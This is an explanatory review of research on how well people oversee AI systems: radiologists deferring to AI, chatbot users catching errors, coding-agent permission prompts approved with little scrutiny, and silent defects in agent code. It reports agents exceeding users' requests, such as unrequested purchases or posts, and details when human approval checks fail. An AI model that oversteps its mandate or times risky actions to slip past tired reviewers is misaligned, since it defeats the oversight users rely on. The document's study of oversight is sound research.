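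Confidence has a separate effect. When residents put a case in the right category despite a misleading AI estimate, 19.4% of their answers still had the wrong next step, in line with the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, happened in only 4.3%. Some residents evidently recognized the kind of case they had but deferred to the AI on what to do. In the mammogram experiment, the inexperienced radiologists rated their own skill at a median of two out of ten and the AI's at nine, which gave them a strong reason to follow it.

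The radiologists may even have been right to defer to the AI. Copying every suggestion would have produced correct answers on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. By the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced would have scored higher if they had deferred more, and the very experienced gained almost nothing overall by using their own judgment. For patients, though, which errors get through may matter more than the total.

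Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions by very different amounts in the two breast-imaging experiments. The moderately experienced radiologists had an average of 5.4 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), presumably counting all their work in radiology. The advanced residents had a similar amount, four or five years. But the radiologists chose the right category for 25% of mammograms with a wrong suggestion, while the advanced residents chose it for 85% of cases with a misleading estimate.

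The residents had an easier job because they read a description of the findings, which someone who has learned the scale can turn into a category by applying rules. The radiologists had to decide what the image showed, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also scored categories more leniently, by grouping the five into three. Their misleading estimates were far from the truth and didn't follow a run of correct ones. Experience therefore seems to protect people best when the case gives them something firm to check the advice against. Otherwise, even a very experienced radiologist has only an uncertain impression, and it isn't foolish to let a second opinion shift it.

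Giving doctors explanations to check may narrow the gap between beginners and experts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which adding heatmaps and other explanations cut the share of manipulated cases that misled junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. With the explanations, such cases still misled senior readers about one time in six, which isn't much better. However, the simulated AI in the mammogram experiment also displayed a heatmap, and its users followed most of its errors.

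Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also help. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite a study in which ten radiology residents assessed mammograms alone and then again with AI. The AI changed their final category in only 9.7% of readings. It affected their confidence about twice as often, usually by raising it. The 9.7% covers both correct and incorrect AI output, so it doesn't measure over-reliance, but it is low compared with the results of experiments in which the AI's suggestion came first.

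The confidence that helps experienced doctors reject bad advice may also lead them to reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They did not test this, and poorly worded questions to the model could also explain the result.

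The protection that experience gives may also weaken as doctors use AI. In four Polish endoscopy centers, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centers introduced AI detection. Three months into routine use, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI had fallen to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without randomizing anyone, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. But if skills do fade with AI use, years of experience will become a worse guide to whether a doctor can catch an AI's errors.

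### From test cases to patients

These experiments share the two weaknesses of test cases mentioned earlier: mistakes harm nobody, and AI errors are unusually common.

The lack of consequences in these experiments probably makes doctors look worse than they are. With a real patient, they might look longer, order another test or ask a colleague, and the experiments on payment suggest that people follow fewer wrong answers when mistakes cost them something. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor may be liable for rejecting a correct recommendation as well as for following a wrong one, so fear of blame could also lead doctors to follow more wrong advice.

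The frequent errors in these studies probably make doctors look better at catching mistakes than they are. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, about half of the residents' cases and 38% of the copilot consultations. Errors this common should make doctors suspicious, and people tend to catch a smaller share of rare errors. The mammogram experiment partly offset this problem by starting with a run of correct suggestions, which gave radiologists a reason to relax before the errors began.

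Test sets also contain a higher share of disease than ordinary screening does. A third of the residents' cases were malignant, whereas standard screening in a large Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite research in which a high share of cancers made readers with AI support more likely to call a case positive. In ordinary screening, an AI that wrongly calls a scan clear would match what the radiologist already expects, which should make the error harder to catch.

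Real systems can also be inaccurate. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see one alert at a time and can't easily tell how a system performs overall. A product with a high error rate can evidently stay in use for some time, so the experiments' error rates are more realistic than they look.

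The Swedish MASAI trial comes closest to showing what happens when patients' health is at stake. It randomized 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have caused symptoms between screenings. The rate of such cancers was no higher with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). This is good evidence that a well-tested system can help patients even if doctors sometimes defer to its mistakes. The trial doesn't show how often they did so, because the extra cancers found with AI could outweigh those that radiologists missed by trusting it.

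## Long conversations about a single question

A radiologist shown an AI's suggestion can accept or reject it. A chatbot user can also ask for reasons, rephrase the question or start again. Each extra question may expose a mistake, but the replies may also contain more arguments for the wrong answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge a model's answers to hard questions. The study belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. The team ran two experiments and reanalyzed older data. In the older data, longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers.

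### Questioning the chatbot

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers wanted questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each person gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The researchers warned participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly beforehand.

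Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, still below the 75% people would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

On the questions the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 final answers (38%) were right. People caught errors less often than this suggests, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model supported the right answer, so there was no error to catch. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Questioning a chatbot can therefore expose its errors, though in this study it usually didn't.

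Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved from their first answer to their last.

### Confirmation bias

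The second experiment, which gave the paper its title, used fixed answers from GPT-4 instead of conversations. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, participants rated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and rated the likelihoods again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final rating. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that some were wrong.

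After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias may have led to it, if people started by trusting the AI's answer and then interpreted the evidence as supporting it.

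The researchers suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words for "at the funeral, I" and differed only in the verb. Someone who looked up the opening words would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly. This could easily make the whole answer seem more reliable, even though it gave no reason to choose one option over the other.

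However, the experiment doesn't establish that confirmation bias caused the increase. The questions were hard, and searching online might lead people towards the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's. Ten other people researched the same questions without AI and got 73% right, about the same as the main groups. It would be more useful to compare how far research moved each group towards GPT-4's wrong answers, which these ten people had never seen. If they moved just as far, the information found online would explain the increase. But ten people are too few to settle this, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to work without AI.

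The main participants' research also helped somewhat, because it moved them towards GPT-4's answer less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

### Conversation length and accuracy

The data on conversation length come from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). People who answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people alone. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge in many subjects, and from a timed version of QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts.

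Recchia and colleagues counted the turns (messages from the person) in about 400 cases from each test and in data from a replication.

| Data | Average turns before a correct answer | Average turns before a wrong answer | Odds ratio per extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | 0.87 |

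The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer differ between conversations one turn apart in length. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1. At a ratio of 0.85, a conversation one turn longer is associated with a 72% chance, and one five turns longer with a 57% chance. At the original study's ratio of 0.93, a conversation five turns longer is associated with a 68% chance.

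Both MMLU results are statistically significant, and neither QuALITY result is. But the replication's odds ratio for QuALITY is almost the same as the one for MMLU. The QuALITY estimate is less certain because the number of turns varied much less (a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 3). The reported p-value of 0.159 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.72 to 1.06, which is compatible with a relation on QuALITY as strong as the one on MMLU. The original QuALITY data are better evidence against such a relation.

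The tests also seem to treat every case as independent. If each participant answered many questions, a few who were talkative and bad at the task could account for some of the pattern.

### Why length may not be the cause

People have little to ask about a question they can already answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and on the model when they didn't. If so, long conversations would be a sign that participants didn't know the answer or found the question hard, not a cause of their errors.

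A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose people answer 200 easy questions, averaging 2 turns and getting 90% right, and 200 hard ones, averaging 6.5 turns and getting 50% right. Suppose also that the number of turns is unrelated to accuracy within each set. Correct answers would still follow an average of 3.61 turns and wrong ones 5.75, almost exactly the pattern in the MMLU replication.

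The researchers' first experiment supports this explanation. Participants knew little about any of the questions, so knowledge should have had less influence on how long they talked. Very short conversations predicted better answers on MMLU, but not in this experiment.

The instructions in the first experiment recommended clearing the chat and starting over because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. If mistakes built up during a conversation, restarting should have helped. Yet in both sets of MMLU data, people who restarted at least once were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because they restarted when they were stuck.

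Restarting also means few of these conversations were long. In the MMLU replication, people averaged 2.38 separate conversations for each question they got right and 3.14 for each one they got wrong. The turn counts seem to cover all of a person's conversations about a question. If so, the average conversation had fewer than two turns. The data provide little evidence about chats that run to 30 messages.

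The model's mistakes could also cause both long conversations and wrong answers. A strange reply leads people to ask more questions and makes them more likely to end up wrong. People might catch the same share of errors in long conversations as in short ones, or even a larger share, and still be less accurate because there were more errors to catch. The analysis can't show whether the catch rate differed, because it uses only the accuracy of final answers.

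Finding a question difficult may even be a sign that someone has noticed an error. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who rated the question as more difficult were more likely to reach the right answer, and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to. When the first answer was right, people who rated the question as more difficult were less accurate. One possible reason is that a question seems easy to people who accept a wrong answer and difficult to people who notice that something doesn't fit.

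### An experiment that would test the effect of length

To find out whether length itself matters, researchers would have to assign conversation lengths at random. In the data from Bowman and colleagues and the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants could stop when they liked. Jones and colleagues came a little closer in their third experiment, which gave some students a hint and no conversation with the chatbot. But comparing a conversation with no conversation doesn't show whether people become worse at catching errors by the twentieth message.

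A better experiment would give everyone the same question and plant the same error in one of the chatbot's replies. It would need three groups:

- a short conversation with the error in it
- a long conversation with the error near the start
- a long conversation with the error near the end

If long conversations wear people out, those who see an error late in a long conversation should catch it less often than those who see it in a short one. If people instead build on an early claim and stop questioning it, those who see the error early in a long conversation should catch it least often. The researchers would have to control whether later replies repeat the error, since the repetition itself might persuade people. They would also need conversations without an error, to measure how often people reject correct claims.

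Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If each person sees one error, it would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the catch rate falls from 40% to 30%. Making people talk for longer than they want to could also bore them, which would lower the catch rate for a different reason. Researchers could instead cap the number of messages at a random limit, but the cap would only affect people who wanted to continue past it.

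Trials that follow chatbot users over weeks or months could show whether people check less as they get used to a chatbot. They would not show the effect of long conversations, because someone can use a chatbot every day and never have one. People may also pay less attention over many separate approvals, but that is a different problem from arguing over one answer.

### Errors that carry over from earlier replies

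Long conversations can let more errors through even if people stay equally careful, because models may make more mistakes in them. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one example, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, so a model that knows only this might answer three hours. The user later adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which leaves 12 an hour, so a model that has already answered three hours has to abandon that answer for the correct one, five hours.

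In "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation", 15 models averaged 90% when they received complete instructions at the start and 65% when the instructions came in pieces. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete solution too early and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced 70% to 90% of such errors to the model's earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the final reply. The share from earlier replies is probably lower in general, because the researchers chose problems that the model could usually solve when it had all the information at once, which makes new mistakes less likely. They also relied on GPT-4o to classify the errors.

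Asking a chatbot the same question again in the same conversation may not reveal an error, because its earlier replies can influence the later ones. Suppose a model gets 75% of two-choice questions right. If its answers were independent, three matching answers would be right about 96% of the time. But if the second and third only repeat the first, the figure stays at 75%. A fresh chat removes the influence of earlier replies, though the model may still make the same mistake because of a gap in its knowledge.

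Challenging the chatbot is not a reliable test either. In *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), simulated users pushed back on answers from three small models from 2024. With one kind of pushback, a Claude model's accuracy fell from 77% after one challenge to 30% after seven. Wrong first answers changed more often than right ones, so a changed answer is some reason to doubt the first one. But a user who keeps objecting may talk a model out of a correct answer.

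More recent models seem to lose less accuracy when a question arrives in pieces. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, tested 13 models on questions about images. When the image was complete but the question arrived over several turns, the average accuracy of the 11 open models fell from 60% to 46%. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy fell only from 69% to 65%, and Gemini-3.7-Flash's from 86% to 84%. These results are hard to compare with the earlier study's because the tasks differed and the researchers told the models that information might arrive over several turns. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash also graded their own answers.

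The two studies found opposite trends in the length of replies. Laban and Hayashi found that answers grew as a conversation went on. In the tests by Sai Teja and colleagues, a model's answers shrank from an average of 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth, although both were much longer than the 18 characters it used when given the whole question at once. The tasks may explain the difference, since code can accumulate additions in a way that a short answer about a picture can't. These findings on length don't show whether longer answers are harder to check.

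The next table estimates how many errors a user would miss if they caught 40% of them, a rate chosen only for illustration. It treats each average score as the share of answers that were correct.

| Models | Errors per 100 answers, all at once | Errors per 100 answers, in pieces | Missed, all at once | Missed, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models in Laban and Hayashi | 10 | 35 | 6 | 21 |
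| 11 open models in Sai Teja and colleagues | 40 | 54 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 31 | 35 | 18 | 21 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 14 | 17 | 8 | 10 |

In the first row, missed errors rise from 6 to 21 even though the user still catches 40% of errors. To keep the number at 6, the user would have to catch 83%. People may catch a larger share when errors are more common, but only if they realize that the model has become less reliable. They may also find an inherited error harder to notice because they have already accepted the reply it came from.

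Restating the whole question at the end of the conversation can recover much of the lost accuracy. It raised the open models' average accuracy from 46% to 67%, higher than when they got the whole question at the start. GPT-5.6-Luna improved from 65% to 72%, and Gemini-3.7-Flash from 84% to 86%. Users can do this by putting all their requirements into one final message, but they still have to check the answer, because models make mistakes even with complete information.

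## Approving an agent's actions over a long session

A programmer using a coding agent may have to approve or reject a hundred requests to edit a file or run a command in one afternoon, whereas someone who questions a chatbot makes one decision at the end of the conversation. Most of the agent's requests are harmless and quick to approve, so the programmer may eventually stop reading them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue". The name suggests tiredness, but people might also stop reading the requests because they are bored, click out of habit or have learned that the requests are nearly always safe.

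### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested how often people refuse a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was fake, so approving it did no damage.

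According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many people, the 95% interval for the overall rate is only about 12% to 16%. The approvals are harder to interpret. Testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so L in the cost-benefit rule was close to zero, and some may have noticed the danger and clicked anyway. We can't tell from the approvals alone who did this and who never read the prompt. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made testers more careful than usual.

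It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers", but Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Anthropic doesn't report their experience or pay, and it doesn't publish the planted commands. A command that looks clearly dangerous to a security engineer may mean nothing to someone else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

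*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate. In one part of the study, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. They allowed or denied each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the job required 94.1% of the time. Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as going too far, since 88% of people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling.

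Yan's participants had nothing to lose either, so a lack of consequences probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's low figure. But supervising the agent was their only task, while Anthropic's testers also had coding to do. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and unwanted actions were common. The study took about 11 minutes and began by asking participants what they would let an agent spend, send, delete or read, which may have made them more alert.

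Anthropic sells Claude Code and published its experiment in an announcement that the tool would ask for fewer approvals by default. A low human catch rate supports that decision, and the company also chose the experiment's commands and setting. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that people stop paying attention to constant approval requests, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks on agents. The low catch rate also needs independent confirmation.

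### The fall from 17% to 5%

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the planted command late in a session, but the overall rate at which testers caught it gives a rough maximum. If everyone else caught it 17% of the time, about 300 people saw it after 50 or more prompts, and about 15 of them refused it. If the rate fell gradually over the session, the late group was smaller. The drop to 5% would be hard to explain by chance in a group of 100, but in a group of 20 it would mean that only one person refused the command.

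Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment compares different people rather than tracking anyone's decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, hasty testers may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Suppose careful people catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty people 5%, at any point in a session. If four-fifths of the people who saw the command early were careful and everyone who saw it late was hasty, the rates would be exactly 17% and 5%, though nobody's attention had changed. A milder version of this extreme case could explain part of the drop.

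Even if the drop is real, it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 cases in which testers approved the dangerous command. If all testers had caught it at the early rate of 17%, about 874 would still have approved it.

### What experiments on vigilance show

The drop resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like device for more than two hours and report when its pointer made a double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long.

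Mackworth found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

Psychologists still disagree about whether detection declines because sensitivity (d') falls or because the criterion rises. In 1963, two research teams reached opposite conclusions. A review in the 1970s mostly favored the criterion, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well, by 0.71 standardized units on average. Klein and Feltmate describe newer challenges to that finding. One is that d' is hard to estimate in many of these experiments because false alarms are so rare. A third possibility is that people stop looking for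 part of the time, which resembles a mixture of the other two.

Anthropic's figures have the same ambiguity, because the company doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. If testers rejected 3% of safe commands early in a session, any one of the three changes in the next table would produce a catch rate of 5%.

| Change by the fiftieth prompt | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands rejected | d' |
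|---|---|---|---|
| None (early in the session) | 17% | 3% | 0.9 |
| People are worse at telling dangerous from safe | 5% | 3% | 0.2 |
| People need stronger grounds to reject | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| People read only three prompts in ten | 5% | 0.9% | 0.7 |

The rejection rate for safe commands would show whether people had mainly become worse at recognizing danger. It would be much less useful for distinguishing a stricter criterion from unread prompts, since 0.5% and 0.9% are so close. How long each person looked at a prompt before clicking would be better evidence for that.

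Comparing permission prompts to radar signals is also doubtful because a radar signal disappears, while a prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, summing up the early research, concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay visible. On that view, the classic experiments would not predict the drop among Anthropic's testers.

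The Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3, may be a closer match to approving an agent's actions. As with permission prompts, the usual response is to press, and the mistake is failing to hold back. People who make more of these mistakes also report more everyday lapses of attention. However, Klein and Feltmate cite a recent argument that the digits are too easy to tell apart for this to be a good test of vigilance. Shell commands are harder to read, so someone may approve one they should have rejected even after looking at it closely.

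### Fatigue, boredom, habit or experience

The leading explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention. The main alternative is that the task is dull and people's minds wander. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls the debate open. Mackworth's results don't settle it, because a half-hour break could relieve either tiredness or boredom. The effect of a telephone call fits boredom a little better, since a call is hardly a rest.

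Repetition can make approval a habit. Someone who has clicked "approve" 50 times may do it again before taking in the request, even if they are neither tired nor bored.

People may also have learned, correctly, that prompts are almost always safe. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are. Using a standard rule for estimating a chance from experience, they would put the chance that the next command is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five safe prompts and 1 in 52 after 50. That lowers p in the cost-benefit rule by about 86%, so a check that was worthwhile early in the session may no longer be, as with any rare error.

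Anthropic's session data can't separate these explanations. As a session goes on, testers have worked longer, clicked more often and seen more safe prompts, so all four predict a decline. An experiment could separate them by planting the command at a randomly chosen point and changing something just before it:

| Explanation | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | A rest |
| Boredom | A different task that is just as demanding |
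| Habit | A prompt with a new layout, or one that needs a different response |
| Learning that prompts are safe | A warning that an earlier prompt was dangerous |

The effects of these changes would overlap somewhat, because a new layout might also relieve boredom and a warning might alarm people enough to overcome tiredness. The experiment would need a control group that continued without any change, and it would also have to count rejections of safe commands.

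In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Time pressure is a fifth explanation, and it doesn't necessarily get worse during a session. The practitioners were describing their own behavior from memory, so their accounts are better evidence that careless approval happens than of why it happens.

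### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who rejected 30 commands at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the dangerous ones. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. An approval rate of 97% would then mean that people were rejecting many safe commands, perhaps because they wanted the agent to do something else.

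The approval rate is informative only if we also know which commands people should have rejected. In the planted-command experiment, we know this for one artificial command per person. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Manual review evidently isn't perfect, but flagged sessions aren't typical, so this figure doesn't measure the share of harmful commands that people miss.

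Many users also prevent prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are broader than they may seem, because an agent allowed to run Python can in practice run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, 80 of which involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically. Some people did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

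A person who switches off approval prompts has decided to let all future commands run without review. This needs a different remedy from carelessly approving a single command, because clearer prompts could help only people who still see them.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This may be partly because people read plans more carefully. Plans arrive less often and explain what the agent intends to do. Most permission prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative kind of request.

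But the gap could exist even if people read both with equal care. A plan can be safe and still take the wrong approach or leave out something the user forgot to mention, so rejecting it is often just the next step in the discussion. A command to list a folder's files gives people little to disagree with. Comparing the two rates has the same problem as interpreting the 97%, because nobody knows how many plans or commands deserved rejection.

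Approving a plan also leaves much of the agent's work unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Yet several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. A study could compare plans and permission prompts directly by showing some people a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a prompt, then counting how many in each group refused it.

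### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

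Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a change of method rather than a decline in care. New users approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The support is weaker than it looks, because new users can also intervene by refusing an approval prompt. If a new user's turn contains three prompts and they refuse 3% of prompts, the rate for all users in the later data, about 9% of their turns would include a refusal. Unless Anthropic already counts refusals as interruptions, adding the two together might show that new users intervene more often than experienced ones.

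If experienced users' turns last twice as long, an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns means slightly fewer interruptions per minute of work. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but Anthropic doesn't report how turn length changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

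People interrupt agents for many reasons besides catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). A rise in interruptions could therefore come from impatience as well as from careful monitoring.

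Anthropic lists two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required approval for every action by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Another possibility is that the people who reach 750 sessions were different from the start. Those who disliked approving every step may have changed the settings or stopped using the tool, and only the first group would appear among its experienced users.

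Watching an agent work and approving each action in advance also protect against different errors. Someone who watches the agent can stop it from spending an hour on the wrong approach, which is hard to spot when approving commands one at a time. But if the agent deletes a database, an interruption a few seconds later is too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample of agents built on its models, but approval in advance matters most for those actions.

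Anthropic uses this study to argue that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because doing so may add friction without making agents safer. The company would benefit commercially if governments followed this advice. Its usage data show that people change how they supervise, but not how many harmful actions each method lets through. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign people of similar experience to approve each step or to monitor and interrupt, plant the same errors in both groups' work, and count how many each group stopped before they caused damage.

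## Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

A coding agent can run only harmless commands and still write a program that does the wrong thing, so someone has to check the finished work as well as the agent's actions. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how often people find and fix a mistake in an agent's finished work when all the automatic checks have passed.

### Code that passes its checks

The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks. In each one, a participant read a list of requirements and asked a coding agent to write one function. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit it, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run "pre-merge checks", automatic tests whose contents they couldn't see. The code had to pass these checks before participants could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks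 covered only basic functionality.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third. A silent defect is an error that gives no visible sign, so this code passed the checks. When the code failed visibly, the checks failed and a comment described the problem.

One task was to calculate each gym member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. For a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it would give a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, and so would reading the code closely.

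The visible failures were much easier to find. Participants couldn't finish until the checks passed, and the comment described what was wrong. Only the silent defects tested whether people would find a problem without being alerted to it.

### How many defects people resolved

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Over both rounds, participants resolved 39% of silent defects, but the rate varied widely between tasks.

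| Task | What the silent defect did | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Listed members in only one of the classes they attended | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.0 | 7.9 |
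| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The gap between Conflicts and Billing is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with only about 12 attempts per task. Most people who check a bill will think of refunds, but fewer will think to test a class that starts at the exact minute another ends. The defect in that code was also just one extra character (`<=` instead of `<`). The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and it is weak evidence about coding agents in general.

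Every participant saw the results, so the improvement in the second round could come from that feedback, from practice, or from both. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. People rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary work. The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so we can't tell whether they became better at spotting defects or just more suspicious.

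### How people missed the defects

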